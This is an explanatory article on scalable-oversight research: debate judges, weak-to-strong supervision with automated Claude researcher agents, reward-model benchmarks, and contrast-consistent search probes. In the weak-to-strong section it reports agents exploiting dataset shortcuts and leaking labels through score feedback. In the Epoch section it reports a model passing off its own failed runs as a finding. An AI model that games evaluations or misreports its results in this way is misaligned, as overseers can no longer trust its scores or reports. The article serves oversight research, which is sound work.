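A higher balanced accuracy does not prove that a judge has become better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, since a judge with some ability can also raise it by moving its approval threshold closer to the middle. The figures for the larger Qwen pair allow a rough check. Its approval rates, macro-F1 scores and share of correct solutions imply that the judge approved about 95% of correct solutions under both methods, while its approval of wrong ones fell from about 62% to 33% with debate. In the signal detection model, that means d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.1. If d′ had stayed at 1.4,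 the best possible threshold would have raised balanced accuracy from 67% to about 75%, but debate raised it to 81%. Some of the gain could therefore come from a change of threshold, but the judge also became better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

Elasky and colleagues report that false positives (approvals of wrong solutions) fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, which sounds much smaller. The figures agree if theirs are shares of all verdicts, because only about a quarter of the solutions in the larger Qwen experiment were wrong. If only 5% of the solutions were correct, as on a very hard set of problems, only about 13% of the same judge's approvals after a debate would be right.

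The researchers later added mathematics problems, where the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice of score. For the gpt-oss pair, macro-F1 was 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate only undid the harm from the writer's one-sided defence. For the larger Qwen pair, debate led consultancy by 15.5 points but the solution alone by 4.9. The three gains on programs and puzzles appear against both baselines.

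### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge can from the problem and solution alone, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it.

To test the classification condition, they compared the macro-F1 of the critic's decisions to agree or disagree against the unaided judge's macro-F1. The critic scored clearly higher in the three successful pairings, 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair, and slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair. A judge's own ability to solve the tasks did not predict whether it would benefit. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and gained 14 points, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing.

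The generator–verifier gap, a model's accuracy at judging solutions minus its accuracy at writing them, also failed to predict the split. It was positive in all five pairings. On harder tasks, the gap could be large even for a model with no skill at judging. A model that solves 5% of problems and rejects every solution it sees is right 95% of the time as a verifier, which gives it a gap of 90 points.

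To assess the condition about checking, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and counted how often it had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, the rate was 78–100% under every method. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, it was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. With Qwen3-4B, it was 61–67% without a critic and 25–53% with one. These weaker judges tended to report that the critic disagreed without testing the objection themselves.

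Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic more than this suggests. Their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's opinion as the verdict would have worked about as well. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make mistakes on harder problems. The researchers still suspect that judges were mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to verify both sides. High rates of checking on correct verdicts do not rule this out, since they exclude the cases in which the judge wrongly agreed with the critic.

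This also makes the classification condition less informative than it looks. If the judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, debate will almost necessarily help whenever the critic starts out more accurate than the judge. Comparing their initial accuracy is still useful before anyone relies on a critic, and it is easy if the tasks have an answer key.

Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. A measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. They considered at least three measures, and the chance that at least one of three such measures would fit is 27% if they are independent of each other. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

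The same reader also asked the researchers whether a setup in which critics are free to agree is debate at all, or just a grader with an assistant. The researchers accept that their version is collaborative. Nobody trained the critic to win, and it had no incentive to mislead the judge. A judge that adopts an honest critic's opinion does well, but debate was originally proposed for models that might be trying to deceive. The critic and the judge also came from the same family of models, so they may miss the same errors.

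### When both players may name the same answer

In 2026, researchers rebuilt Irving and colleagues' image test so that the players propose answers in turn. The first player names what the image shows. The two players then reveal four of the image's 36 cells to a weak classifier that acts as judge. The researchers compared three rules for the second player and trained a separate judge for each.

| Second player's role | Judge's accuracy on handwritten digits |
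|---|---|
| Lowers the judge's confidence in the first player's digit | 92.3% |
| Names a digit straight after the first player | 58.4% |
| Names a digit after all the cells are visible | 87.8% |

The judges in these results could not see which digits the players had named. A judge shown random cells scored 60.6%, so naming a digit early made the revealed cells no more useful than random ones. If the first player is right, the second does best by naming the same digit. Their scores then cancel out, whichever cells they reveal, so neither has a reason to choose informative ones. Assigning the players opposing sides prevents this by forcing them to disagree. The researchers argue against forcing disagreement on open questions, where there is no reliable way to measure whether two answers really differ. They prefer to have the second player commit last.

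In this test, debate did no better than consultancy, where a single player argues for an answer. Judges that could see the first player's digit reached 94.4% accuracy with consultancy and between 93.3% and 94.1% in the two-turn debates. They had mostly learned to believe the first player, but they penalised its false claims enough to keep it honest most of the time.

The players could exploit a judge trained only on random cells, and the results for that judge were different. To vary the players' strength, the researchers used quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few available moves. Their play ranges from random, when they choose from all the moves, to the best move they can find, when they choose from only one. As a lone advocate went from random to best play, the share of images on which it named the right answer fell by 3 to 23 points across six sets of images. In debate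 the share stayed roughly level, but at its best it was at most 2.9 points higher than from averaging the judge's verdicts over all possible sets of four cells. The second player seems mainly to have stopped the first from finding the rare cells that fool the judge.

One design is especially relevant to free-form answers because the judge only had to say whether the first player's claim was correct. In ten of thirteen runs, the players ended up naming the right class about 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes, even though the judge's training error fell throughout. This can happen because a judge that calls every claim incorrect is right 90% of the time when 90% of the claims are wrong. The researchers' remedy is to train the judge to divide its probability among all the possible answers, but they say it is unclear how to do this when the question is open and nobody can list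 the answers.

Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem because they did not train the writer, the critic or the judge on the verdicts. Their results therefore show how accurate the labels are for models without that training, but not what a model would learn if it were rewarded according to the labels.

### Work without an answer key

Programs and puzzles don't come with answer options, but they can still be marked against a correct/incorrect key. Much paid work has neither options nor a key. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each of the six models had its own workspace, roughly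 the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores each output by the share of items it meets on a rubric, a list of the criteria Epoch would use to assess an employee. A score of 100% would mean that the task could safely be automated. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Readers can easily mistake that figure for an accuracy, but it has no chance baseline, and nobody knows what a careless attempt would score. Easy items may account for much of it. Hong and colleagues count a 65% output as a failure because Epoch would reject it or ask for revisions if a person had submitted it. They also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing mastered tasks keeps the test useful, but the average can then understate how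 much of Epoch's work models can do.

A simple answer key would have trouble catching these errors. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on other models' output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader would recognize the finding as false only after asking why the runs had failed. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

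In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a November test of those two newer models and four others on Epoch's work. None of the six met the standard either, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

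## A weak model teaching a strong one with two-way labels

Debate is meant to help a weak judge reach the right verdict, while research on weak-to-strong supervision assumes that the weak supervisor will keep making mistakes and tests whether a stronger model can learn from its labels without copying the errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this with two models. They train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a large model, the student, trains on those labels. The teacher stands in for people, and the student for a future system that people can no longer check.

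To see what the student could have learned from a perfect supervisor, Burns and colleagues also train the large model on correct labels. The accuracy it reaches is the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student climbs from the teacher's level towards it:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has gained 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0. A student can have a high PGR without high accuracy. With the same teacher and ceiling, a PGR of 0.97 means the student is right 79.4% of the time.

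Correcting for guessing leaves PGR unchanged. On two-option questions, the three accuracies become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and the student still recovers half the gap between teacher and ceiling. But PGR is unstable when that gap is narrow. On one text classification task in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the teacher scored 66.3% and the ceiling was 70.8%. Eight training methods produced students that scored between 64.4% and 70.2%, but their PGRs ranged from −43% to 86%.

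### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose the teacher labels 60% of examples correctly and its errors are random. A student that cannot memorise each error does best by learning the correct rule, because that rule fits most of the labels. With two possible labels, the teacher has to be right more than half the time for this to work. With ten, it could be right 30% of the time and still choose the correct label more often than any other, provided it spread its errors over the other nine.

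Real teachers make systematic errors, which a student can learn. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained only to match the teacher should imitate it perfectly and get a PGR of 0. They hoped that large models would do better in practice because such models already have much of the ability the task requires, so the labels only have to show which task to perform.

This also means that a positive PGR doesn't show how much the student learned from the teacher. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well when prompted with five correctly labelled examples as after training on correct labels. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same models with no extra training.

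### Three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. For the first, they converted 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question became several items, each showing the question with one candidate answer for the model to label correct or incorrect. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question, and randomly dropped items from any dataset where one label made up more than 55% of the items. The second task was chess, in which the model had to write the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, so that developers can use its scores to train the chatbot.

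| Task | What the student decides | Score from guessing | PGR with plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Whether one answer is correct | 50% | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Which move to write | Low, as most positions allow many moves | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% at best when teacher and student were close in size |
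| Reward modelling | Which of two replies a person preferred | 50% | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The best and the worst results both come from two-way labels, so the number of options alone cannot explain the pattern. The tasks also differ in subject. The pretraining data included chess games by strong players, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that it also included simple science questions like those in one of the datasets. It is probably harder to learn from pretraining which of two replies a particular person preferred. Training differed too, since the students went through the language data twice, the chess data five times and the preference data once.

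One experiment improved the results on reward modelling without changing the format. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to write the replies in the dataset, both good and bad, with no information about which ones people preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. Stopping the training at the best moment brought it to 30–40%, close to the other two tasks, but this requires the correct labels and so isn't a usable method. They list the gap between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question. Measuring the effect of format would require testing the same teacher and student on the same questions in several formats.

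Students can also beat their teachers when there are many possible answers. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A student built on a newer vision model reached 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 0.42. The newer model had learned from images without category labels, so this result doesn't depend on similar questions in its pretraining either. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports gains on interactive tasks, where the student learned from full sequences of a weak model's actions.

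### A training method that assumes half the answers are right

The largest improvement on the language tasks came from rewarding the student for trusting itself. Burns and colleagues added a second term to the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce):

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher's label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own rounded answer)

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

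The rounding uses the label balance by setting the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as correct, rather than every answer the student rates above 50%. If the student considers 20 of the 32 answers in a batch probably correct, the method treats only the 16 highest-rated as correct. Burns and colleagues say this is practical only when there are few possible labels. The adjusted threshold made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but helped significantly in a few, so most of the improvement probably doesn't come from the even split.

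The same threshold could still cause errors with a realistic mixture of answers. If 5% of a model's answers to hard problems were correct, it would wrongly mark at least 45% of the batch as correct. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of correct answers from the teacher's labels when the data are unbalanced, but a teacher that approves too many answers would then pass on that bias. They got poor results on highly unbalanced data in early tests of related methods that also rewarded confidence.

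### Handing the search to Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to automate this research. They gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. All three tests required a two-way decision: which of two chat replies is better, whether a mathematics solution is correct, and whether a program is correct.

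Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat test, and their best PGR was 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents could invent their own methods and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions make a test set more like a practice set, and the best of many attempts will look better than it is.

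The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and code, allowing only their settings to change. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on what the student could already judge without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

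### Rewarding answers that survive a change of order

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, directly uses the two-way format. It begins with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a "true or false" signal inside a model without using labels. The student trains mainly on pairs where this signal matches the teacher's label. The method then makes small random changes to the student and favours those that earn a higher reward on unlabelled pairs.

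That reward depends on what happens when the two replies change places. Let p be the student's probability that A is better than B when A comes first, and q its probability that B is better than A when B comes first. Since one reply must be better, p should equal 1 − q. The reward for a pair is

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. If A is in fact better, four kinds of student would earn the following.

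| Student | p | q | Consistency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Favours whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The reward discourages a preference for one position, but it doesn't depend on whether the student's answers are right. A student that always preferred the longer reply would earn a high reward. Only the earlier steps, which use the teacher's labels, push the student towards the right answers. The PGR of 0.93 measures the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the reward added. The reward is also unsuited to ties, because the correct answer for two equally good replies is 0.5, which earns nothing.

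When the correct labels are known, testing a judge on both orders of a pair is stricter than testing it on one. The training method in *J1* (2025) rewards a judge only if it picks the better reply in both orders. A judge that flips a coin each time succeeds on 25% of pairs instead of 50%, and one that always picks the first reply never succeeds. A judge that decides by an irrelevant feature, such as length, can still succeed half the time. If ties are allowed, the agreement expected by chance depends on how often a judge uses each verdict, as *mimeo* (2026) notes. A judge that calls 80% of pairs a tie at random and splits the rest evenly between the two replies will agree with itself across the two orders 66% of the time.

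A judge's overall consistency is also a poor guide to how well it ranks texts. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare pairs of school texts and student essays in both orders, then checked the resulting rankings against human ratings. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both orders only 22% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 78% of the time, but their rankings matched the human one about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Judges mostly reversed their choices on texts of similar quality, where a mistake hardly affects the ranking. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on pairs that were far apart in quality. Its correlation with consistency on all pairs was 0.56, which was not statistically significant. The study tested finished judges, so it doesn't directly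 show what happens when a model trains for consistency.

### Shortcuts that balanced labels did not remove

Wen and colleagues tried to keep the agents from predicting labels without judging the answers. In the programming test, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so the agents couldn't infer the label from a problem's difficulty.

The agents found other clues. On mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher and label answers by how common they were. On code, the solutions came from several language models, and agents learned to group them by the model that had probably written them and identify the groups with more correct solutions. Balancing correct and incorrect solutions at each difficulty level does not prevent this. Suppose one model writes half the solutions and gets 80%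 right, and another writes the other half and gets 20% right. Half of all solutions are correct, but anyone who can tell the two models apart can label 80% of them correctly.

Some agents also ran the programs against tests to find out whether they worked. Because each item had only two possible labels, feedback on the overall score could reveal individual answers. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks.

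These shortcuts depend on the two-way format to different degrees. Popularity is informative only because the dataset contains many candidate solutions to the same problem. A supervisor could also use popularity with free-form answers, by collecting many from a model and taking the most common one. That might be a sensible way to find the right answer, but it would make PGR meaningless as a measure of learning from a weak teacher. Running the code is also a good way to check a program, and the agents could do it because the researchers had chosen work that software can check. The score feedback leak depends most directly on the format, since a free-form answer has far more than two possible values.

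Testing on different data, the usual check for shortcuts, did not reveal them. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder programming problems and competition mathematics, but methods that exploited patterns in the datasets also did well on these. The researchers had built the new tests the same way as the old ones, so the patterns were probably still present. They therefore used only the chat test for the main search.

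### No clear gain in production

Wen and colleagues also tried one method in Anthropic's training system, on preference data for Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, its PGR on the chat test was 0.78, well below the best.

The method corrects the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. The untrained student sees each pair in both orders, under several prompts, and the method records how strongly it leans towards answering "A" or "B". It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on pairs of that kind, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and says B is better, while the student gives A a probability of 90%. The combined probability for A is

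(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student gives A only 55%, the combined probability is about 0.45 and the teacher's label stands.

According to Wen and colleagues, the student's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels in this way. They suspect they failed to bring out what the model knew because they only asked it to answer with a single letter. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by letting the model reason before choosing, which might have worked better. If they are right, the method failed because single-letter answers gave too little information on the larger model's data, although they had given enough on the small test. This was one method in one early trial, so the result is weak evidence about other methods.

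*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" research tasks, with clear success criteria, from "fuzzy" ones, where even experts may disagree. It cites the weak-to-strong study as an example of agents optimising a metric, and notes that people still have to judge whether a better score reflects a real improvement. PGR is crisp because the researchers have the correct labels, which a supervisor of a superhuman system would not have.

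A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), relied less on any single test. It had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, using three to five benchmarks for each. Some benchmarks used a model to grade free-form answers or whole conversations. The agents' leading methods also improved results on a hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. The study had no weak teacher, so it is evidence about automated research on measurable problems and leaves open whether weak supervision works on free-form tasks. A revised version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

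### What a preference label leaves out

The chat test and reward modelling both use pairwise comparisons. Reward models usually learn from these through the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each reply a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Replies scored 9 and 7 give a probability of 88%, as do replies scored 3 and 1. Adding 100 to every score for a given prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A student with a PGR of 1 on such data would have learned everything preference labels could teach it, but might still be unable to tell when both replies are wrong.

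A two-way label doesn't record how good the two replies are, and this can affect what a model learns. *AIR* (2025) controlled the margin between the two replies and found that models trained on pairs of good replies did better than models trained on pairs of poor ones, by 9.35 points across several benchmarks. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a much weaker effect with 2,000 pairs of each kind. Good pairs slightly helped a Mistral model, and poor pairs slightly helped a Llama model. But both replies in each pair had the same score, so neither model could learn much from the preference.

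A plain preference label also doesn't show how much better one reply is than the other. In a simulation, Brocai and Becker created judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. Judges that made more of their mistakes on pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings. Pairwise accuracy, and any PGR calculated from it, weights every mistake equally.

### Choosing the best of four

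*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which have one correct reply and three incorrect ones. Random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of replies. Models score about 20 points lower on the new test.

Much of that drop could come from the format. In the signal detection model from the first section, a judge that picks the right answer from 90% of pairs has a d′ of about 1.8. With three wrong answers of the same quality instead of one, it would be right about 78% of the time, a fall of 12 points with no change in the judge or the difficulty of the replies. The new prompts are probably harder too, since Malik and colleagues designed them to be challenging, so the 20-point drop doesn't measure either effect alone.

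A choice among four replies still guarantees that one is right, but one part of RewardBench 2 allows more than one right answer. It has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it earns further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If it scores "red" 8, "green" 4 and a wrong answer 3, the order is right, but it misses the further credit because red and green are 4 points apart and green is only 1 point above the wrong answer. Two later papers, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), exclude these prompts because their methods need a single best reply.

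Malik and colleagues checked how well benchmark scores predict reward models' performance in two practical uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models choosing from 16 answers, performance had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. This task is similar to the benchmark, except that all 16 answers may be wrong. The benchmark was less predictive for reinforcement learning, where the reward model's scores are used to train the language model. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, and some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little benefit when they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained.

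## Finding a truth direction from pairs of opposite statements

One of the Claude agents' methods started from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a technique that needs no labels from a supervisor. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to answer yes-or-no questions from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A model may repeat people's mistakes if it was trained to imitate them, or give wrong answers they can't detect if it was trained to win their approval. If the model still represents which statements are true, a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) might recover the right answer.

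### Building the pairs

CCS begins with contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both texts in each pair, called x⁺ and x⁻, through the model and record the activations at the end of each text.

The activations in a pair differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is useful, but the first is usually larger. If the first difference stayed in the data, a probe could give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. These probabilities would be consistent with each other, but the probe would answer yes to every question.

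The researchers therefore subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose that, along some direction in the activations, the word "Yes" adds 10, a true statement adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. The "Yes" texts then have values of 11 or 9. If half of them are true, the average is 10, and subtracting it leaves +1 for the true texts and −1 for the false ones.

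The probe turns each adjusted activation φ(x) into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, which defines a direction in the activations, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the θ and b that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

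The first term is a consistency constraint, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes low confidence. It is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
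| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the researchers average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 in the second row. They treat an average above 0.5 as one answer and an average below 0.5 as the other.

This loss relies on the two-way format because it assumes that exactly one completion is true. Suppose one completion says that Australia's capital is Sydney and the other says that it is Melbourne, when it is actually Canberra. A probe that correctly gives both a probability of 0 has a loss of 1, four times the loss of a probe that gives both 0.5, so training would push the probe away from the correct answer.

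### Results on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They turned them all into questions with two possible answers, balanced the labels, and took 1,000 questions from each (500 from COPA, a smaller set about causes and effects). For topic questions, the two choices were the right category and a wrong one chosen at random. The figures below are averages over five models, excluding a sixth, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

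| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that half fall on each side | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 83.7% |

After correction for guessing, CCS scores 0.42 and the labelled probe 0.67. CCS scored almost 13 points higher than the adjusted answers on T5, an open model from Google, but two points lower on RoBERTa. The adjustment in the second row relies on balanced labels, like the even split in weak-to-strong training.

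The researchers also tried to make models answer wrongly while their internal knowledge stayed the same. They put absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of the adjusted answers from UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result comes closest to the method's purpose, but it is weak evidence. Most of the other models hardly reacted to the absurd answers. Burns and colleagues also found that putting correct answers before the question had a similar effect, so the text may have confused UnifiedQA without leading it to imitate falsehoods.

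### Which end of the direction means "true"

The CCS loss, like the agents' reward for consistent answers, does not depend on whether the answers are correct. The second and third rows of the loss table give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the researchers still have to decide which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy on the test questions under both choices and reported the higher one.

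The reported accuracy therefore can't fall below 50%. A probe that guesses independently on 100 questions gets 50 right on average, but typically lands about four above or below that. Scoring it both ways and keeping the higher score counts every deviation as a gain, so guessing averages about 54%. With 400 test questions, as in most of these experiments, it averages about 52%.

An untrained probe can do much better than that because its errors on different questions aren't independent. If truth accounts for much of the difference between the two texts in a pair, a random direction will usually be slightly aligned with truth or slightly opposed to it, and even a slight alignment can make the probe right or wrong on many questions at once. One random probe might be right 75% of the time and another 25%. Their average accuracy is 50%, but both score 75% if each probe's sign is chosen to give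 the higher accuracy.

Roger (2023) found in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some "easy" datasets, where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

A broader comparison partly supports both of them. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) averaged results over five datasets and the activations of several models. Random probes scored 64%, CCS 71% and probes trained on labels 87%. CCS therefore covers 57% of the distance from 50% to the labelled probes' score, but only 31% of the distance from the random probes' score.

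Choosing the sign takes one bit of information from the labels, and Burns and colleagues suggest a way to choose it without labels. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one must be true and the other false. The statement "both are true" must then be false, so whichever end the probe puts it at is the false end. This would work in principle for a model that represents "and" correctly, but the reported accuracies don't depend on it. It would also work for any consistent set of beliefs, whoever holds them.

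### Why any feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The consistency term is then

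[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

and the confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The loss is perfect, and the probe answers yes to every question with an even number of letters.

A second theorem starts from any existing probe. On any questions one likes, replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The answers to those questions flip, but the loss stays the same. (The proof uses a slightly corrected loss. The original treats confidence near 0 and near 1 differently, so that a probe forced to give the same output every time does best with 0.4.)

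The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the outcome depends on which feature stands out most in the activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether that feature is truth.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

In their simplest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After the final word "positive" or "negative", they added "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, always using the same word for both texts in a pair. Unsupervised probes then scored about 50% on whether the review was positive. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on labels still worked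 well, so the information about the reviews was still present but less prominent.

The next experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed the effect clearly only when the prompt stated Alice's opinion several times.

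In the prompt, Alice's opinion and the answer to be judged each contained the word "positive" or "negative", and the probes may only have detected whether the two words matched. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that this explanation is simpler than the probes having found what Alice believes, and fits equally well.

A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question. Alice sorted texts by topic but, because she disliked capitalism, always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but were accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer, though plots of the activations suggested that they might also have been at risk of this error. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues,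 2024) could not reproduce the effect on three other models, where CCS remained accurate.

The evidence is therefore strongest for obvious features that the researchers added, and weakest for the most important case, in which a model simulates somebody whose views the text only implies. The conceptual objection doesn't depend on these results. Anybody with coherent beliefs will treat a statement and its negation as opposites, so a consistency constraint can't distinguish what the model represents as true from what it represents a particular person as believing.

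Burns has suggested that a model would have only a few such truth-like features, so a little more information would be enough to pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

### How much the pairs do by themselves

Most of the accuracy of CCS seems to come from the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary the most. They subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair, applied PCA to the differences, and classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. This method has no term for logical consistency, but it averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. After correction for guessing,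 that is 95% of the CCS score.

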